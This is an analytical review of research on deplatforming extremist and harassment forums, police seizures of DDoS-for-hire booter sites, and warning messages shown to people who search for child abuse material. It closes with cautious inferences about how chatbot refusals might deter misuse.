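The forum reappeared at a Russian address, protected by DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor of Cloudflare. DDoS-Guard dropped it two days later, and another company, DiamWall, protected it until 15 September. By 18 September all its addresses had stopped working, including the one on the dark web, and the forum was offline for about a week. It went down for another week in late October, after Zayo, one of about 15 companies at the top level of the internet's network, refused to carry its traffic. It returned on 30 October and was mostly stable for the rest of the year.

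Each company removed its own service, but until mid-September members faced something closer to friction than removal, because they only had to find the new address. Posting fell by about 20% after Cloudflare withdrew. Within a day, most visitors had moved from the forum's main address to its Russian one. The publicity also increased searches for the forum sevenfold and visits by at least half, though only for a few days.

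When none of the forum's web addresses worked, members gathered in its Telegram channels. On some days in October and November, posts on the forum and Telegram combined exceeded the forum's volume before the campaign. Telegram activity declined once the forum was back. Vu and colleagues found no significant change in activity at Lolcow Farm, the forum's main rival, but its users post anonymously, so some Kiwi Farms members could have joined undetected. Unlike Parler's users, most of those who remained active seem to have waited for their old site to return instead of choosing a new one.

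### Who stayed and who left

By the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits on Kiwi Farms were all about half their earlier level. To see who had left, Vu and colleagues separated the core, the 9% of members who had written about 80% of all posts, from the casual users who had written the rest. About 49% of the core posted at least once after Cloudflare's withdrawal, compared with 13% of casual users. Vu and colleagues conclude that the disruption mainly drove away casual users.

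The percentages are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. The groups contain all 57,589 people who had posted since the forum opened in 2013, so someone who wrote two posts in 2015 and then stopped counts among the casual users who "left" in 2022. Occasional posters are more likely than devoted ones to have stopped posting years earlier, so some of the gap between the groups would exist without any campaign. A comparison limited to people active in the summer of 2022 would have been more informative.

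Posting fell by half, which also suggests that core members left. If casual users wrote only a fifth of the posts, losing all of them would have reduced posting by only a fifth. The core members who stayed were almost as active as before, averaging about 3 posts a day instead of 3.5. Unless casual users were writing a much larger share of posts by 2022 than over the forum's whole life, many core members must have left. The campaign may therefore have deterred a larger number of committed people than the study's summary implies.

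The forum also gained 1,488 newcomers, who soon posted about as often as the core. Google's Perspective software, which estimates how offensive readers would find a text, scored their posts in the first two weeks 2 to 2.5 times higher than before for toxicity and for attacks on people's identity. The scores then fell to the level of established members, whose own scores had peaked more briefly when the Twitter campaign began. The study does not establish why the newcomers came, and some may have been hostile to the forum.

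None of these figures measure harassment. Vu and colleagues had no police reports or complaints from victims, so they could not tell whether halving the forum's activity spared anyone from harassment. A few dozen persistent members could do most of the harm to a target, and posting volume would barely change if they left.

### Why the forum survived

Vu and colleagues consider the campaign a success if it aimed to hurt the forum, but a failure if it aimed to close it. They attribute much of the forum's survival to its owner, Joshua Moon. Unlike members of a banned Reddit community, whose discussions only Reddit holds in full, Moon had his own copy of the forum and could put it back online wherever he found a host. As companies dropped him, he built his own protection against attacks and moved the forum to a hosting company he had founded.

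The campaigners' activity faded sooner. They posted nearly 900 tweets on 25 August, fewer than 100 a day a few weeks later, and almost none by late September. The activist who started the campaign declared the forum dead and said she was moving on. When the forum came back, few people were still pressing companies to act.

The companies were also reluctant to act. Cloudflare, DDoS-Guard and DiamWall all said that judging content was not their job. Harica, a Greek organisation and one of only two that issue security certificates for dark-web sites, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke the forum's certificates, then postponed the decision a day later. Vu and colleagues doubt that a government could do better by serving court orders on one supplier after another, because each step would take months, whereas the companies had needed only hours or days. They think takedowns work better when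 the authorities can arrest the person who runs the site. Prosecuting Moon was difficult because he had publicly disowned his members' crimes.

The forum recovered from further attacks in 2023, and its activity, which had halved, at one point returned to its earlier level. The forum operated mainly on the dark web from May to July, then returned to the ordinary web behind its own protection system, KiwiFlare, though it was not very stable at first. Van Schenck reports that in February 2024 members raised more than $150,000 in a week for lawsuits to defend the forum's infrastructure.

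Van Schenck (2026), in *Replatformization and the expansion of the alt-tech ecosystem on kiwi farms*, follows this rebuilding up to 2025. The paper argues that the forum needed money, labour, organisations and a cause to rally its members, as well as technical skill. It also argues that the rebuilding effort grew and the forum became more hostile after each attempt at removal. The growth in infrastructure is well documented, but the claim about hostility rests on an interpretation of a single case. The toxicity scores from 2022 rose only for weeks, though they cannot rule out a slower change over the following years.

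The criminologists' point about motivated offenders learning new skills applies more to the operator, Moon, than to his users, most of whom only had to remember a web address. Moon had to become his own hosting and security provider, which made him harder to remove than he had been in 2022.

### Activity, toxicity and audience after a move

Neither case can show whether people who move to another site become more active or more extreme. Gettr, an imitation of Twitter launched in July 2021, allows a closer comparison. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compares 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who could still use both sites. The two groups discussed similar subjects and shared an audience.

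On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of those who still had Twitter. The difference mostly reflects how little Gettr appealed to people who could post elsewhere, since 69% of the users who still had Twitter were active there on an average day. It does not show that the bans caused a fivefold increase in activity. When the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr in January 2022 and quit after ten days, many recent arrivals left too, while banned users who had joined earlier did not leave faster than before.

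The researchers could not retrieve the banned users' old tweets, so they do not know whether these users posted more or less after the ban. Their sample also leaves out anyone who stopped posting altogether or moved somewhere other than Gettr, so it describes how users behave after moving but cannot show what share of banned users moved to another platform.

Users banned from Twitter were about as civil on Gettr as those who still had Twitter accounts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median toxicity of their posts was 0.05, compared with 0.04 for the other group, and it hardly changed the longer they stayed. Users with access to both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where their median was 0.09. Mekacher and colleagues suggest this is because they had political opponents to attack on Twitter but few on Gettr. A low score on Gettr is therefore not good evidence of moderate views.

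The evidence from Gab, an older and more extreme network, is less reassuring. In response to the Capitol attack, Twitter suspended more than 70,000 accounts and Facebook removed over 20,000 groups and pages. *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023) reports that posts on Gab rose from about 58,000 a day in the month before the attack to 129,000 in the month after, then fell to 74,000 by April. Hate speech on Gab also increased and stayed high for months.

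Buntain and colleagues tracked the site as a whole rather than individual people, so the increase could come from new arrivals who had written the same things elsewhere. In tests, fewer than half of the posts their software labelled as hateful were hateful, and it missed about half of the hateful posts. A 2021 study by Ali and colleagues, which they cite, did follow individuals from Twitter and Reddit to Gab and found that they became more active and more toxic. Mekacher and colleagues think the difference from Gettr may come from the destination rather than the ban itself. The rise in toxicity among r/The_Donald's members after they moved to their own site fits that explanation, but nobody has tested it across several platforms at once.

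There is stronger evidence that people who move lose much of their audience. Britain First, a British far-right group, had 1.8 million followers on Facebook before Facebook removed it in 2018 and about 12,000 on Gab afterwards, according to a study that Buntain and colleagues cite. That is less than 1% of its former following, although follower counts include many people who never read a post. Curiosity about the alternatives also fades quickly. By April 2021, American searches for Gab had fallen to 6% of their January level, though they were still twice as high as in December.

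Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming accounts after the January 6th insurrection at the US Capitol* summarises a study in *Nature* of more than 500,000 Twitter users, which found that the suspensions also reduced the circulation of misinformation on Twitter. Misinformation circulated less even among remaining users who had followed the suspended accounts. The researchers could not say how large the effect was, because the riot and the suspensions came within days of each other. Many other people who spread misinformation left Twitter without being suspended, and some may have continued elsewhere.

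For harms that depend on reaching many people, such as spreading false claims about an election, losing an audience can outweigh an increase in activity. Losing an audience does much less to prevent harms that need only a few willing participants, such as harassing one person or planning an attack.

### A large site and a small one

Parler had millions of users, most of whom had little reason to wait for it to return because they could easily switch to similar sites. A social network becomes less useful as its members leave, so even a temporary shutdown could do permanent damage. Kiwi Farms needed only a server and a few thousand regulars, who valued that particular forum and each other's company. Removal was more effective against Parler as a site, but its most committed users could easily replace it. Because Kiwi Farms members had no equally good substitute, keeping the forum offline might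 have achieved more than closing Parler did, but nobody managed to do so.

Size is only part of the explanation. Gab resembled Parler more than Kiwi Farms, yet it survived a similar shutdown in 2018, after a man who had announced his intentions there murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue. According to a review published by the Social Science Research Council, Gab found a new domain registrar and was back online within six days. It later built or found replacements for its payment, storage and other services. A determined operator can keep a larger site online too, if the site can do without the mass audience that app stores bring.

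Sites that want to reach app-store users are easier to influence without removing them. In July 2022, Google told the makers of apps in its Play Store to moderate violent threats and certain kinds of misinformation more strictly or risk suspension. McRae (2025), in *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, examined 28 million posts by 62,000 users of Gettr and Truth Social, which the rule affected, and Gab, which was already excluded from the store. Threatening posts fell sharply on Gettr and Truth Social relative to Gab. The drop was largest among the users who had posted the most threats, and it lasted through the end of the study in December 2024.

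McRae found no sign that users who left Gettr took their threats to Gab, and suggests that the lack of publicity helped. McRae found no press coverage of the rule, and Gettr and Truth Social stayed online, so users had nothing to rally around and no immediate need to move. However, McRae checked only Gab for displaced threats, so they could have moved to private Telegram channels. The rule also reduced lawful posts about election fraud and vaccines. It worked because Gettr and Truth Social could lose their place in the app store. Google has no comparable leverage over a forum that people open in a browser.

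## Police takedowns of services that sell cyberattacks

Booters, also called stressers, are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, the floods of traffic that Cloudflare had kept away from Kiwi Farms. Customers open an account, enter a target and pay. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical price at $10 to $20 a month, for attacks strong enough to disrupt a home connection or a website without specialist protection. Most attacks last only a few minutes. Gamers use them against opponents, and teenagers have used them to disrupt online school exams.

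A booter resembles a hazardous AI model more closely than a forum does. Members of a banned forum can still talk to one another elsewhere, but most of a booter's customers could not launch an attack without it. The security blog Krebs on Security (2019) compared booters to hired muscle available to even completely unskilled users. Europol, the EU's police agency, also stresses how little technical knowledge customers need, but according to The Hacker News, it warns that skilled attackers may use booters too.

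The parallel is imperfect because an AI company can withdraw its own model, whereas the police have to shut down booters whose operators want to stay in business. The source code of many booters has also leaked, so a newcomer can set one up without writing the code. In that respect, a booter is more like an open-weight model than a chatbot that only one company runs.

Researchers can also measure the net effect of removal better for booters than for forums. Many booter attacks work by reflection. The booter sends small requests with a forged return address to badly configured devices, which then send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run decoy devices, called honeypots, that look open to this abuse and record each attempt. Because honeypots count attacks from any booter, they capture displacement from one booter to another. They also count something close to the harm itself,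 which the studies of Reddit, Parler and Kiwi Farms could not do.

### Crackdowns before 2022

Collier and colleagues used honeypot data to look for the effects of police action between June 2016 and April 2019. The largest operation came in December 2018, when the FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests. Attacks fell to about 32% below the expected trend for ten weeks. Seizing a single large booter, Webstresser, in April 2018 reduced attacks by about 21% for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

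Adding friction reduced attacks for at least as long as removing booters did. In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. The booters stayed online but became harder to find, and attacks fell by about 30% for 13 weeks. The closure may not have caused the whole reduction, because in December 2016 police in 13 countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter customers. Collier and colleagues also looked for periods when attacks were unusually low before matching them to events, which makes it easier to mistake a chance dip for the effect of an event.

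After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid a booter called vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. Switching required no technical skill, but this payment friction was enough to stop most of them from buying attacks from vDOS. Some may have bought attacks elsewhere, and vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

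### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating at the time. American authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old operator. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more addresses, belonging to 11 booters. Nine of the 11 had lost an address in December and come back.

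In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured what happened after the seizures. Vu had also led the Kiwi Farms study. Some of the researchers had helped the police test and rank booters beforehand, and the team hosted the warning page shown at the seized addresses, which gave them a log of 20.7 million page requests. They added web traffic estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, four sources of attack data, 1,704 HackForums posts and more than 34,000 messages from booters' Telegram channels.

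Of the 48 booters that the FBI seized in December, 23 never came back and 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones but had a different ending, such as one replacing ".com". Some operators had bought spare addresses in advance. All 11 booters seized in May returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. The operators who remained by then had already shown that they would rebuild, and they had become quicker at registering a new address and getting a site running on it.

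The sites that returned did not regain their earlier traffic. The seized addresses together drew 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the December seizures, and their replacements drew about 5,000 two weeks after. Vu and colleagues describe this as a loss of 80–90%, although their rounded daily figures suggest a loss nearer 80%. After the May seizures, the replacements drew hardly any visitors. By September 2023, traffic to all the old and new addresses combined had fallen to about 4,000 visits a day.

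### How far attacks fell, and for how long

Vu and colleagues analysed each source of attack data with an interrupted time series, the method Chandrasekharan and colleagues used for Reddit's quarantines, but they also adjusted for the season. The last two columns of the table show their regression coefficients as percentages. UDP and TCP are two basic ways of sending data over the internet. Reflected attacks use UDP, so a fall in UDP attacks is a clearer sign of reduced booter activity than a fall in TCP attacks.

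| Source of data | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 | Modelled fall after the seizures | Modelled fall at Christmas 2021, with no seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | No clear change |
| Netscout, a security company: UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 18% |
| Netscout: TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | No clear change | 20% |
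| Booters' own published counts | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | No clear change |

Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20–40% worldwide, but the modelled figures are imprecise. For Hopscotch, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 3% to about 62%. The booters' own counts are far higher than anyone else's and are more useful for judging the direction of change than the number of attacks.

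Christmas is a larger problem, because attacks in the Hopscotch data and in Netscout's UDP data fell by about as much in December 2021, when police seized nothing, as in December 2022. Vu and colleagues point out that all four sources recorded a significant fall only in 2022, when Netscout's UDP count also reached its lowest level. They conclude that the seizures probably did reduce attacks, but that the measured fall is an upper limit on their effect. Their data covered only two Christmases, one of them with seizures, so there was little data for separating the effect of the seizures from that of the holidays.

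The reduction lasted about six weeks at most. By February 2023 the Hopscotch count had passed its earlier level. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any source, although the AmpPot estimate, a fall of about a third, is too uncertain to rule out a real effect. Vu and colleagues say that attacks recovered in about the same time as in 2018, but the earlier paper found that the 2018 reduction lasted ten weeks.

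A fall of 20,000 attacks a week for six weeks comes to roughly 120,000 attacks. Hopscotch recorded 4.6 million attacks over two years, or about 2.3 million a year, so even if the seizures caused the whole fall, they prevented about 5% of a year's attacks. Preventing those attacks matters to the people who would have been victims, but the effect is small for an operation that took down half the working booters.

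### Fewer visits but as many attacks

If returning booters had lost most of their visitors, other services must have been supplying the attacks by February. The booters' own counts partly show which ones. Two large booters, which together claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds of seizures and stayed roughly the same size. The growth came from small new services, none of which won a large share of the market. In 2018, by contrast, one surviving booter ended up with about 60% of a recovering market.

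Vu and colleagues did not measure traffic to these new services, so the steep drop in visits to the old ones does not show how many customers stopped attacking people. The attack counts, which recovered, are a closer measure of the takedowns' net effect.

Visits are also a poor measure of attacks because some customers buy in bulk. Booters can sell their capacity to other booters through an automated connection, and the ten largest suppliers handled 97% of these requests. One customer, probably a reseller, kept sending around 500 requests a day to a seized booter for weeks, apparently unaware of the seizure. Losing a few customers like this may reduce the total number of attacks more than losing thousands of people who each attack occasionally.

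The log of the warning page nevertheless suggests that many users were casual and that most were not experienced criminals. Of the roughly 653,000 internet addresses that reached the page, 75% tried only one seized booter. Only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the user's location, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. The 75% would also include people who tried one seized site and then found a working one, so it is not an estimate of how many gave up.

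### Warnings, advertisements and decoy sites

The police also tried to change the minds of booter customers, many of whom believed that buying an attack was legal or that nobody enforced the law. British police started with direct warnings. In 2015, after someone leaked the customer database of a booter called LizardStresser, the police arrested six people and visited about 50 others at home to tell them to stop. *Booting the Booters* cannot isolate the effect of such visits, because its model starts after the 2015 visits and the next large round, in December 2016, fell within the 13 weeks after the HackForums closure.

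Advertisements are easier to evaluate because police can run them in one country and not another. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid Google to show a legal warning to people in Britain who searched for booters. Attacks on British targets, which had been rising, levelled off, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Collier and colleagues estimate that the slope of the trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1 for Britain and rose from 5.3 to 6.8 for the United States. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets began to rise again within a few months after it ended.

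Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly discouraged people who had never used a booter, since existing users would have less reason to search for one. This agrees with the evidence that Reddit's quarantines mainly deterred newcomers. However, the British result has been hard to repeat. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) examined seven campaigns in six European countries during 2021 and 2022, using difference-in-differences with six other European countries for comparison. It found mixed effects and no clear short-term reduction in attacks.

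The honeypot studies could have missed a real effect of the advertisements. Honeypots record the victim's location but not the attacker's, and leaked data from one booter indicated that only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that booter was typical, Dutch advertisements could influence only about half of the attacks on Dutch targets. In Norway, Google ended the campaign early because it decided that the police had broken its advertising rules. The message may also matter. In a Dutch test, Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon found that people engaged more with advertisements about the social consequences of an attack, such as spoiling a game for friends, than with threats of punishment. They measured engagement with the advertisements and the pages they linked to, not attacks.

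For the December 2022 operation, the NCA also set up decoy websites that looked like ordinary booters. It told people who registered that they were dealing with the police, and officers visited a few of them in person. The decoys received about 7,000 visits in two months. On their busiest day, 30 December, they drew a third as many visits as all the seized and returning booters from the December operation. Interest disappeared about a week later. The NCA revealed the scheme in March 2023, which gave customers a reason to distrust any booter they did not know.

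After the takedowns, some booter users and operators became more wary. On HackForums, people warned one another to avoid suspicious sites, and Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest there than five years earlier, when users had mostly mocked the abilities of the British police. Users also claimed much less often that booters were legal. Messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months. One operator wrote that the income was too risky to last, another put his source code up for sale, and others looked for ordinary programming work.

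The discussion on HackForums is weaker evidence of deterrence than the attack counts. NCA officers posted on the forum and prompted much of the discussion, and members had already moved towards fraud and get-rich-quick schemes. People who kept buying attacks had little reason to say so. The decoys, advertisements and seizures also overlapped in time, so Vu and colleagues could not say how much each contributed, and the number of attacks rose again despite all three.

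### Whether a niche market would be a success

Vu and colleagues argue that repeated police pressure can make booters less reliable, harder to advertise and harder to trust, though they do not expect it to eliminate them. They say it would be a significant achievement to turn a mass market into "a problem of skilled individuals". Their summary for general readers, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, instead describes the aim as a shift from a casual tool for teenagers and gamers to a niche service for more committed criminals. These outcomes differ because a committed customer may have no technical skill and could still use a niche booter.

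The argument has some force. Seizing websites will not stop a determined attacker from renting or building a network of hacked computers, but if booters become hard to find, a pupil who is annoyed about an exam will probably do something else. Police also regard booters as an entry point to cybercrime, so keeping teenagers away from them might prevent more serious offences later, although nobody has yet shown that it does. Counts of denial-of-service attacks would not include those offences.

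The measured recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market had already become a niche by 2023. If casual customers had left for good and the rest had behaved as before, attacks should have stayed below their earlier level. The casual customers may have moved to the new small booters, in which case the market had not become a niche. Or they may have left while the remaining customers launched more attacks each, in which case the market had become a niche without making victims safer. Vu and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations, because honeypots do not record who ordered an attack. Some attacks may also have come from people who never used booters.

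Their claim is therefore better understood as an aim for future policy than as a result. The more modest claim that the seizures give victims some relief at the worst time of year is also uncertain. Police choose December because they expect more attacks during school holidays, but Vu and colleagues note that attacks often fall around Christmas anyway.

### From occasional raids to a routine

Police have since carried out seizures more often and issued far more warnings. According to the National Crime Agency (NCA), a 15-country operation in December 2024 took down 27 booters, led to three arrests, and identified 300 users for further action. Earlier that year, the NCA sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from its search results, a form of visibility reduction. Vu and colleagues report that booters have now almost disappeared from search engines, but their attack data end in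 June 2023, before those requests.

The April 2026 round was larger. CyberScoop's *Officials seize 53 DDoS-for-hire domains in ongoing crackdown* reports that authorities from 21 countries took down 53 web addresses, arrested four people and carried out 25 searches. They obtained details of more than three million accounts from seized databases and sent over 75,000 emails and letters telling people to stop. That is about one message for every 40 accounts, though many accounts may be duplicates or belong to people who never bought an attack. The authorities also had more than 100 advertisements for booters removed from search results and bought advertisements of their own aimed at young people.

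These figures describe police activity, not its effect on attacks. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, issued the same week, reports more than 100 seized addresses in four years but says booters have "continued to proliferate" because they are so easy to use. Two of the services seized that week each advertised tens of thousands of attacks a day.

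Five months later the department seized NightmareStresser, which called itself the longest-running service of its kind. Greig (2026) notes in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* that the department had already seized an address connected to it in 2022. According to security researchers, by 2026 the site had more than 550,000 users and sold attacks for between €25 and €19,999. Greig, citing court documents, reports hundreds of attacks since 2022, but Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, reports hundreds of thousands, which fits the number of users better.

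## Warnings shown to people who search for child abuse material

The police advertisements aimed at booter users appeared beside search results that still worked. Some search engines and pornography sites go further when a search suggests that someone wants sexual images of children, withholding the results and showing a message instead. Among interventions whose effects have been measured, this is the closest parallel to a chatbot's refusal, because both obstruct a particular person at the moment of a request but leave that person able to reword it or try elsewhere. One difference is that seeking these images is a crime in all the countries discussed here, while much of what chatbots refuse to answer is legal to ask.

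### Google's new message

Google has shown a warning above the results of searches for child abuse material since 2013. In most countries it told people that the material was illegal and how to report it. In February 2025 Google replaced it with a message that also describes the harm to children and the consequences for the searcher, and links directly to confidential services for people who want to stop. A June 2026 study used Google's search logs to measure the effect of the change.

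The study covers about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that received the new message, including the United States, Germany and Australia. It compares them with about 372,000 sessions in Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google filtered the results but showed no warning before or after the change. Every session contained at least one search that Google's software classified as seeking abuse material. The study measured whether the user made another such search in the same session.

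The researchers used difference-in-differences and estimated that the new message lowered the share of sessions with a further search by 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 5.0. This means that of every 1,000 people who made one such search, about 38 who would have made another in the same session did not. When the researchers used only the European countries that received the message, the estimated fall was 5.6 points. People in the nine countries had already been seeing the old warning, so these figures measure the effect of improving the warning, not the effect of showing a warning where there was none. Google also changed the wording, layout and links at the same time, so it is impossible to say which of these changes mattered.

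Google keeps such detailed data for only 90 days, and by the time the researchers chose the comparison countries, they could recover only about three weeks of data from before the launch. The two groups moved in parallel over those weeks, but that is a short time to detect a difference in trend. The researchers also tried comparing languages within the same country, such as English and Spanish in the United States, but had to give up because the trends before the launch did not match.

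The timing of the effect is also a little odd. A message that works on first sight should work on the first day, but the fall became statistically significant only about two weeks after the launch. Weekly estimates are noisier than the overall one, so the delay may mean little. The effect then shrank in the fifth and sixth weeks, which the researchers attributed to two news stories. Danish police had arrested a former politician over abuse material, and Austrian police had acted against vigilantes who attacked gay men while claiming to hunt paedophiles. Curious people in both countries probably made a single search that resembled an offender's and then stopped, which would have lowered the rate of further searches in the comparison group and hidden part of the message's effect. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing the anomaly. And if one arrest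 in Denmark can shift the comparison group, other events could too. The effect returned and seemed to settle from the seventh week.

### A baseline from Pornhub

Whether a fall of 3.8 points is large depends on how many sessions would otherwise have continued. Data from Pornhub's British site give a rough estimate of that baseline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined about 2.2 million sessions in which the site had shown a warning between May 2022 and April 2023. About 18% of them included a further search of the same kind, which triggered another warning. If 18% were also the starting rate on Google, the new message would have cut it by about a fifth. If the starting rate were 50%, the cut would be only about 8%. The comparison is crude because Pornhub defines a session by a browser cookie, which can last for weeks, and because its users saw a scripted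 chatbot as well as a warning.

The 82% does not show that the warning worked. Pornhub had no unwarned group for comparison, and some of these people would never have searched again anyway, particularly as some of the searches that triggered a warning were ambiguous. Scanlan and colleagues report that the share of searches triggering a warning fell over the two years. It was 0.101% in July 2021, when Pornhub showed the message alone, 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot, and 0.088% in July 2023, after Pornhub had switched the chatbot off. This is consistent with a modest effect of the chatbot, but the months are a year apart and the researchers acknowledge that other factors may have contributed. The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*, however, credits the decrease to the chatbot, which the foundation helped to develop.

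The evaluators could not compare searches before and after Pornhub introduced its warning in February 2021, because the data they were given begin in July. That comparison would have been more useful, since it could have shown what an explanation adds to a bare refusal on a site of that size. According to *Protecting children by deterring online sexual offending*, a 2021 briefing by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the British charity that runs the helpline, people who searched Pornhub for child abuse material had previously seen only "No Results Found". The new page explained that the images were illegal and harmful and offered help.

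### Trials with a decoy website

A team of mostly Australian researchers has run randomized trials that include some participants who saw no warning. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department review of crime prevention programmes, the team built a real fitness website and used social media to attract young Australian men to it. The site advertised a fake pornography site that claimed to show women just above the legal age, as a lawful substitute for abuse material. Men who clicked went either straight to the fake site's entrance or to a full-screen warning first. Anyone who then chose to enter saw only a maintenance notice.

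The first trial, *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, randomly assigned 419 people to see one of four warnings or none. Of those who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the site, compared with 48% of those told that viewing such material might be illegal and lead to arrest. In a second trial, which CrimeSolutions also reviews, the advertisement offered free pornography to men who uploaded sexual images of women. Without a warning, 60% tried to enter, compared with 43% after one. The third trial, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), compared a legal warning with messages offering confidential help. About three quarters of the men who saw no message tried to enter, compared with 35% to 47% in the groups that saw one. Both kinds of message reduced attempts to enter, and adding a picture made no difference.

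Like the Google study, these trials found that a message can stop some people, but their effects, from 17 to about 40 points, were several times larger. This is partly because they compared a warning with no warning, while Google compared a new warning with an old one. The men in the trials were also casual users who had come to read about bodybuilding and clicked on an advertisement, whereas Google's users had typed in a search. Warned men also had to get past one more screen than unwarned men, so some of the effect may come from the extra click rather than the message.

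The wording of the warnings also seems to have mattered, at least in the first trial. Warnings about harm to the viewer or to the women shown had smaller effects than legal warnings, and the smaller effects were not statistically reliable. But each group had only 65 to 100 men, so a moderate difference between messages would be hard to detect.

### Searchers on the dark web

People who look for abuse material through Tor, the anonymity network, have already gone to more trouble than most Google users. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested new warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for Tor sites. Ahmia blocks searches for abuse material and shows a warning instead of results. The study compared the 70 days before the warnings changed, in the summer of 2025, with the 70 days after. About 3.1 million of the site's 19.6 million searches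 triggered a warning.

The new warnings had no detectable effect on how often people made such searches. The estimated effect was an 8% reduction in the odds, with a confidence interval from a 25% reduction to a 13% increase, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as Google's. Ahmia also keeps no record linking one search to the next, so the study could not measure whether a given person stopped after a warning, as the Google study did. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that earlier measures may already have stopped the people who were easiest to deter, since these searches fell by 57.7% on Ahmia between 2017 and 2024 while total searches doubled.

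Many people who search for abuse material on Ahmia may be determined but unskilled. The site does not return such material, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues think these users have sought out anonymity but have not yet learned their way around the dark web. If so, the warning reaches them while they still depend on a search engine. Someone who already knows a forum's address has no reason to visit Ahmia and will not see it.

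### Clicks on offers of help

The messages also aim to send people to services that help them stop. The rates at which people clicked differ enormously:

| Setting | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google, nine countries | Sessions with a click on a help button | 0.73% |
| Google, Britain | The same, in the month before and the month after the new message | 0.5%, then 1.7% |
| Pornhub, Britain | Chatbot appearances that led to a visit to the help website | About 0.02% |
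| Ahmia | Warnings that led to a click on a help link, before and after the new messages | 8.7%, then 15.7% |

Britain is a separate case because its old Google warning already had a help button. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation counted 24,300 clicks from that warning in its first five years, or about 13 a day. The 2025 redesign of the warning brought the charity's website roughly 33 extra visitors a day.

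On Google, the fall in further searches was about five times as large as the share of sessions in which someone clicked a link in the message, so most people who stopped because of the message probably did not follow its links. They may have reacted to the mention of consequences, or to learning that someone had noticed their search.

The dark web has by far the highest click rate, which is surprising because its users ought to be more committed. Layout explains some of the difference, since Ahmia's warning page offers little else to click on, while Google's message sits above ordinary news and educational results. Google's figures also include people who were only following a news story. Even a neutral message in the new layout raised Ahmia's rate to 12.2%. But on seven days when Ahmia chose the message at random for each search, all eight persuasive messages did better than the neutral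 one, and the best stressed the harm to children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also cite survey evidence that a considerable proportion of people who view this material want to stop. Someone can be determined enough to install special software and still be ready to accept help, though a click does not show that anyone completed a programme.

### Where else people could have gone

None of these measurements can distinguish a person who gave up from one who went somewhere else. The Google researchers acknowledge that a user who closes the page and stops looks the same in their logs as one who closes it and opens Tor. They tracked sessions rather than people, so someone who came back the next day would also count as a success, as would someone who reworded the search well enough to get past Google's classifier. Scanlan and colleagues found that people whose first action on Pornhub was a banned search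 usually stayed and watched legal videos, which would be a welcome kind of displacement, but they could not see whether the same people later visited other sites.

An older study, *Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015), found that searches for abuse material fell by 67% in a year after Google and Microsoft began to block results and show warnings in 2013. According to SiliconANGLE (2015), searches on the Russian engine Yandex, which had taken no such measures, did not change over the three years of the study. This is evidence against a large shift to Yandex, but people could have moved to other search engines, and The Independent reports that Steel cautioned that people were still actively using unfiltered ones. The 67% fall also cannot be credited to the warnings, because Google and Microsoft blocked results at the same time, and people have little reason to repeat a search that returns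 nothing.

### What this suggests for chatbot refusals

No trial described here tested an AI model that declines a request, so the lessons for refusals are inferences. The most likely inference is that a refusal that gives a reason, mentions consequences and says where to get help would stop somewhat more people from trying again than a bare "I can't help with that". If Google's results are a guide, the gain would be a few people in every hundred, most of them casual users. The larger effects in the decoy trials probably apply only to people who make a harmful request on impulse. Repetition may also make the message less effective, since requests for information about help through Pornhub's chatbot fell most sharply after its first three months.

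Offering help makes sense for only some kinds of misuse. A person who asks a chatbot about hurting someone may be in distress and may follow a link to support, as some of Ahmia's users followed links to a self-help programme. A fraudster who wants a phishing email has no such problem for a support service to address. Warnings about detection are credible from a company that can read the conversation and close the account, but not from an open-weight model running on the user's own computer.

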